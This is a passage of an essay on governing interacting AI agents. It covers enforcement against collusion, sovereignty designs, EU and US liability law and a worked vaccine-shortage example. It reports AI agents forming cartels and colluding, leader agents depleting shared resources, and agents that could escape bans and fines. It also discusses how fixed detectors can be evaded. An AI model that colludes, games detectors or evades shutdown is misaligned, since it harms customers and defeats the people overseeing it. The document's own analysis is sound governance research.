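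The experiment compared the institution with a weak written ban, which appeared only in the prompt, alongside an instruction to maximise profit, and which nobody enforced. A developer could instead train a model not to collude, and Anthropic's vending machine agents did stop forming cartels after a change in training. Besides penalties, the institution gave firms a notice in every round with their own standing, their rival's, and advice to diversify their production. No firms received the notices without the fines, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the advice.

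The researchers also chose the detector's signals to suit this type of collusion and adjusted the institution's settings in preliminary runs, though they fixed those settings before the main test. The severity scores were based on two of the same signals, how far each firm specialised and how concentrated each market was, so a firm that followed the advice to diversify would improve its score even if customers did not benefit.

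For example, if both firms made 30 units of each product, customers would pay $70, the same as if the firms divided the market completely. Each firm would earn $1,500, more than they would by competing. But the severity score would show no collusion, because neither firm would specialise or dominate a market. The detector's other signal, for firms whose output stayed too similar, might have caught them.

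Market outcomes triggered the penalties, but the penalties fell on individual firms. In that respect they were rules on the parts based on the state of the whole system, like a catch limit based on the state of a whole fish stock. The experiment is good evidence that enforcing such rules can work much better than writing a ban into a prompt. It only modestly supports the comparative claim, because it did not test better-trained agents or compare the costs of the two approaches.

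### One ruler, several platforms or divided powers

Somebody would have to run an institution like this on a network that many companies share. Bariach and Law compare a world of ungoverned agents to the "state of nature" that the 17th-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes described. Hobbes thought people could escape constant conflict only by giving up some of their freedom to a sovereign with power over them all.

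Baronchelli borrows a different idea from Hobbes, that people who authorise a representative to make an agreement are bound by it. This fits a person who sends an agent to buy a flight. But thousands of such deals can also set going prices and standard terms, which nobody authorised and which may be hard to challenge. Baronchelli prefers to divide powers among institutions, as in financial markets, and rejects a single sovereign. In those markets, an exchange can stop trading, a regulator can investigate and a court can hear appeals.

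| Design | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| One sovereign authority | It can settle any dispute and apply the same rules to everyone | Its mistakes and abuses affect the whole network |
| Platforms that each rule their own agents | They can see what their agents do and stop them quickly | Nobody can settle disputes between platforms |
| Divided powers | One body can correct another | Decisions are slower, and each body may leave a problem to the others |

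Simulations give some idea of the risks of a single ruler. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents shared a fund that doubled after each round, up to a limit. When the agents had equal power, five of the six models in the main comparison preserved the fund in every run. With a "king" that chose last and could take everything left, only GPT-4o preserved it in every run, and four of the models never preserved it. Limiting what the ruler could take changed the result for GPT-5, which never preserved the fund under a king but always did under a "boss", which also chose last but could take no more than anyone else.

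A leader's goals matter too. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compared groups with permanent leaders, elected leaders and no leader in a fishery that could last up to six rounds. With GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful, the fishery lasted 1.9 rounds on average without a leader, 4.5 with elected leaders, and 5.8 under a permanent leader that gave weight to both its own catch and the group's. Under a permanent leader that aimed to outdo the others, it lasted only 1.1 rounds.

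Elections therefore gave some protection against a bad leader, but sometimes did worse than a good one. The comparison with leaderless groups is less clear, because groups with elections contained four candidates with assigned personalities. Some of these candidates took very few fish, and their restraint may explain part of the improvement. The competitive leader also did much of the damage through its own catch, which averaged about 35 units a round when each agent's sustainable share was about six.

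Real authorities also risk *regulatory capture*, in which companies come to control the regulator that is meant to control them. Dividing powers makes capture harder because a company has to win over several bodies, but it offers little protection if the companies do most of the supervising themselves. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a "morally binding" commitment that AI executives signed at the White House in September. Under this commitment, each company's board is in charge of its audits, and no government body would collect reports or penalise a company that broke its word.

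### Can an institution keep up with its agents?

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby raised a more general objection in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He argued that a regulator needs responses as varied as the disturbances it has to counter. Suppose 12 kinds of disturbance can hit a system and, for any given response, each leads to a different result. A regulator that always responds in the same way gets 12 different results. With three possible responses it can reduce these to four at best, and it needs 12 responses to get the same result every time.

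AI agents can invent new ways to cheat, while the institution in the two-firm test had only four warning signs and a few escalating penalties. Ashby's law suggests that a fixed list like this will eventually miss something. It might miss, for example, firms that share both markets and charge too much. But an institution only has to respond to differences that affect the result. A harbourmaster who can weigh every catch, for instance, does not need a separate rule for each way of overfishing. An institution can also reduce the variety of behaviour it faces by limiting what agents can do, such as by letting them send only "yes" or "no".

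Internet companies have a less encouraging record. *The Networked Leviathan*, a book about how platforms govern their human users, attributes the companies' failures to prevent fraud and misinformation partly to the complexity of their products and user bases, which fits Ashby's law, and partly to their incentives. More varied responses would not solve the incentive problem, because a platform that profits from activity may not want to suspend its busiest agents.

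Penalties also work only if someone can enforce them. *Sovereign Agents* (2026) describes agents on decentralised computer networks that hold their own cryptographic keys, manage digital money and can keep running without any one authority's permission. A marketplace could ban such an agent but might not be able to shut it down or collect a fine. The ban would matter only if the agent had few other places to trade, so one platform would find it hard to discipline such agents alone.

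Institutions can work with smaller penalties or less surveillance if some of the agents want them to work and report violations, including their own. In the earlier example, an outside detector caught 20 percent of collusion, so the penalty had to be 500. If one of the colluding agents also confesses half of the time, independently of the detector, the chance of detection rises to 60 percent and the penalty needed falls to 167.

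Some agents report wrongdoing, as several did in the DeepMind experiment, but an institution also needs someone to receive the reports and act on them. In markets too fast for people to follow, this may have to be another AI agent. If that agent ignores reports or sides with the cheats, the institution will fail however good its rules are, so its designers still have to find out whether they can trust the agent.

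## Whom do present laws hold responsible for what many AI agents do together?

Most of the institutions proposed for AI agents do not exist yet, so anyone harmed by a group of agents has to rely on ordinary law and a few new AI statutes.

Suppose a hospital, a medicine wholesaler and a haulage company each run an AI agent. The hospital's agent must always have enough vaccine on order to last until the next delivery. The wholesaler's agent must reserve refrigerated lorry space for every order, and the haulier's agent must quote realistic delivery times. One week a breakdown raises the quoted time from 10 days to 20. The hospital uses 100 doses a day, so its agent increases its order from 1,000 doses to 2,000, and the wholesaler's agent reserves twice as much space. With less space free, the haulier's agent quotes 40 days, the hospital's agent orders 4,000 doses, and the wholesaler's agent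 reserves all the remaining space. A small clinic that orders by phone gets no vaccine for a month and loses €200,000 in cancelled appointments.

Every agent followed its instructions. The hospital saw slow deliveries, the wholesaler saw large orders, and the haulier saw heavy demand. Any of them could have stopped the spiral with a simple limit, such as a cap of 20 days' supply on the hospital's orders, but none of them knew it was happening.

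### What the EU's rules cover

The EU AI Act gives separate duties to providers of general-purpose AI models, providers of AI systems, and the *deployers* that use those systems. Its strictest rules for systems apply only to "high-risk" uses, such as hiring staff or helping to run a power grid. Ordering vaccine and booking lorries probably do not qualify. Nugteren points out in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that many agents fall outside the high-risk categories, so together they can create risks that no provider has to assess. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would treat linked agents as one system if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose, but this would not cover three companies' agents with separate purposes.

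More of the Act would apply if the three agents helped to run a power grid. Their providers would have to assess foreseeable risks. Under Article 72(2), their monitoring after sale "shall include an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems" where relevant. But each provider would analyse only what its own system encountered, and Nugteren notes that the Act has no mechanism for providers to share what they find. These rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but a political agreement has postponed them.

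The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. According to Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they became enforceable for new models a year later, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The most demanding rules concern *systemic risk*, which the Act ties to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The effects must also be large enough to matter across the EU market or to society as a whole, so one clinic's lost income would not count.

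Providers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety chapter lists "mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models/systems" and collusion with them among the model tendencies that could create systemic risk. It also lists interactions with other AI systems as a possible source of risk. The four risks that every signatory must assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must consider interaction as a possible cause of these or other systemic risks, but they do not have to assess failures between agents as a separate category.

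The Code is also vague about what a provider should do. It mentions techniques for safe "ecosystems of AI agents" only as an example of a suitable safety measure, though Nugteren describes them as a requirement. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) complain in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that the Code doesn't make clear whether model providers have any responsibility for harm that arises only between agents.

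### Who has to report an incident?

Nobody would have to report the clinic's loss under these rules. If the agents had seriously disrupted a power grid, a model provider that followed the Code would have to tell the EU's AI Office within two days of learning that its model was involved. Under the high-risk rules, the providers of the three systems would report to national authorities instead. Each provider would describe the events in its own logs, so Nugteren concludes that no authority would receive a full account of what happened.

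Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the Commission's draft guidance on reporting assumes a single system causes each incident. The AI Act is somewhat broader, because its definition of a serious incident includes harm that a system causes indirectly. A provider whose agent was one of several causes could therefore still have to report the incident, but it would first have to discover that its agent had contributed.

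Fernández Ashman and colleagues also object that the draft guidance gives users, researchers and whistleblowers no formal way to report an incident. This matters because outsiders may be the first to notice a problem that involves several companies. In the example, the clinic knows something has gone wrong before any of the three companies does.

### What three US states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models) to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also requires the state to accept incident reports from the public. But the law mainly addresses catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

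One clause in SB 53 excludes harm that a model causes together with other software if the model did not "materially contribute" to it. This is reasonable when a model played a trivial part in an accident. But if a disaster had many small causes, each developer might argue that its model's contribution was not material.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the New York law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and they can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

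| Rules | Who has the duties | When they apply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, models with systemic risk | Model providers | Since August 2025 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| EU, high-risk systems | System providers and deployers | Postponed from August 2026 | Assess risks, monitor systems in use, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly large frontier developers | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days |
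| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | From January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

The state laws would impose no duties on the hospital, the wholesaler or the haulier, because they only use AI models. An Illinois auditor could examine the developer of each model, but would have no reason to compare the three companies' records.

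### Could the clinic sue?

The clinic would have to find out whose agents had taken the lorry space, then prove that at least one of the companies had been careless. Each company could reply that its instructions were sensible and that it could not have foreseen what the other agents would do. This defence will probably weaken as such interactions become common. If the clinic proved that several careless companies had caused a single loss, courts in many countries would let it claim the full amount from any of them.

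Another difficulty for the clinic is that, in many countries, a business usually cannot recover purely financial losses from strangers who were merely careless. The clinic might have had no claim even if three human clerks had made the same bookings, so its loss does not by itself prove that AI law has a gap.

Someone physically injured by interacting agents would have a stronger claim in the EU. A revised Product Liability Directive covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and victims do not have to prove carelessness. When deciding whether a product was defective, a court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with it. If several companies are liable for the same injury, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. The directive does not cover a business's lost income.

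Legal scholars disagree about how much else has to change. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Maarten Herbosch argues that liability law needs only targeted changes, since courts already face similar problems of causation in medical malpractice cases. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to design agents for high-stakes work to refuse to break the law. That could prevent many harms, but it would not have helped the clinic, because none of the three agents did anything illegal. A bill that US Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2026 would require consumer-facing agents, but no others, to keep records of their actions.

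### Registering agents

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes requiring agents by law to register, as companies do. Anyone suing a company can look up where to send the legal papers without tracing its shareholders. A register of agents could similarly link each one to a person or business legally responsible for it. Companies would have to check that an agent was registered before dealing with it, so a government could quickly shut an agent out of the market by cancelling its registration.

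New York has opened registration ahead of the RAISE Act's start date, but only for large developers, not for agents. A register of agents would be an improvement because the clinic could look up whom to sue, but it would not show which company was at fault. A regulator would also have little reason to cancel any of the three registrations, since each agent had behaved properly.

Hadfield thinks the law may eventually have to let AI agents own property and be sued in their own names. The agents would then need assets or insurance to pay claims, because a plaintiff who won a case against an agent with no money would collect nothing.

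### Five things for governments and companies to do

In September 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation published a memo based on a workshop it had held with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* summarises its five areas for action, each of which would address a different part of the clinic's problem:

- **Identify:** standard agent IDs would show whose agents had reserved the lorries.
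- **Evaluate:** tests with several agents might have revealed that a delay could make orders spiral.
- **Monitor:** an automatic system could have paused new bookings when they began to double.
- **Report:** the clinic could have raised the alarm before the shortage spread.
- **Incentivise:** liability rules, insurance and purchasing standards could reward companies that take precautions.

These aims are sensible, and the foundation planned a follow-up seminar on which organisations were best placed to carry them out. Insurance may be especially hard to arrange, because Fernández Ashman and colleagues report that several insurers, including AIG, were seeking to exclude some AI-related liabilities from their cover.

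### The Australian framework

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, gives the most detailed answer to the question of who can act. Its *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) argues that groups of agents need different governance from single agents, for three main reasons. Some types of failure occur only when agents interact. Failures also "do not decompose across individual agents", so governance has to target the whole system. And one agent's mistake can spread or grow as others act on it. The Australian government commissioned the framework to inform policy but has not committed to following it.

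The framework has three tiers, which depend on how much governance the agents share.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | How the vaccine example could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation controls all of them | One company owns the hospital, the wholesaler and the lorries |
| Federated | Several organisations accept common rules | All three companies book through a platform with its own terms |
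| Open | Nobody governs the whole | The three agents deal with each other over the internet |

In the first tier, the owner can test all the agents together, starting with a few in a closed environment and adding faults such as late replies. It can also make the agents exchange information in a fixed format. Reid and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that passes on a contractor's travel request as plain text. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. If the request had been a form with the departure airport left blank, the booking agent would have stopped and asked. With a similar form, the wholesaler could have seen how many of the hospital's 4,000 doses were only to cover the delay.

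In the second tier, the platform could require that form and limit how much space anyone reserved. In the third, each company can protect itself by checking and limiting its own dealings, but fixing the wider problem depends on public infrastructure and voluntary standards. A company can also misjudge which tier it is in. The hospital might think it runs a single agent that deals with human suppliers, not realising that the suppliers now use agents too.

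The clinic's problem may still be unusual. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies and found in mid-2026 that few were deliberately connecting agents to one another. Legislators may therefore have some time to test rules before such connections become common.

### Should the duties stay with developers and deployers?

There are good reasons to keep regulating the companies that make and use agents. Regulators can find and fine these companies, which can change an agent's training or instructions more easily than anyone else. When Anthropic's vending machine agents formed cartels, the company solved the problem by changing how it trained them.

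Regulators can also require companies to test for group effects. No developer could test every combination, since even 50 widely used agents form 19,600 groups of three. Nugteren suggests testing how an agent behaves under pressures such as competition, conflicting instructions and partners with different goals. Deployers, who can see how they use the agents, would do most of the testing, and model providers would have to disclose what they had not tested. A test in which suppliers kept quoting longer delays could have shown that the hospital agent ordered more each time.

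Such tests will miss some problems, and it can be hard to work out afterwards what went wrong. Nugteren cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a failure only 53.5 percent of the time, and the exact step 14.2 percent of the time. Newer models may well do better, but the researchers had complete logs, while each company in the vaccine example has only its own.

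Financial regulators faced a similar problem after the Flash Crash, and they could explain the crash largely because they had the power to collect trading records from many firms. Nugteren wants the AI Office to develop a way to coordinate investigations across AI providers. The companies would still have the duties, but these would include giving their records to an investigator who could compare them. In the vaccine example, that investigator could see orders, reservations and delivery times rise in turn, and tell the hospital to cap its orders. But the investigation would probably not begin until someone reported the problem, and the clinic, which noticed it first, might have nowhere to report it.
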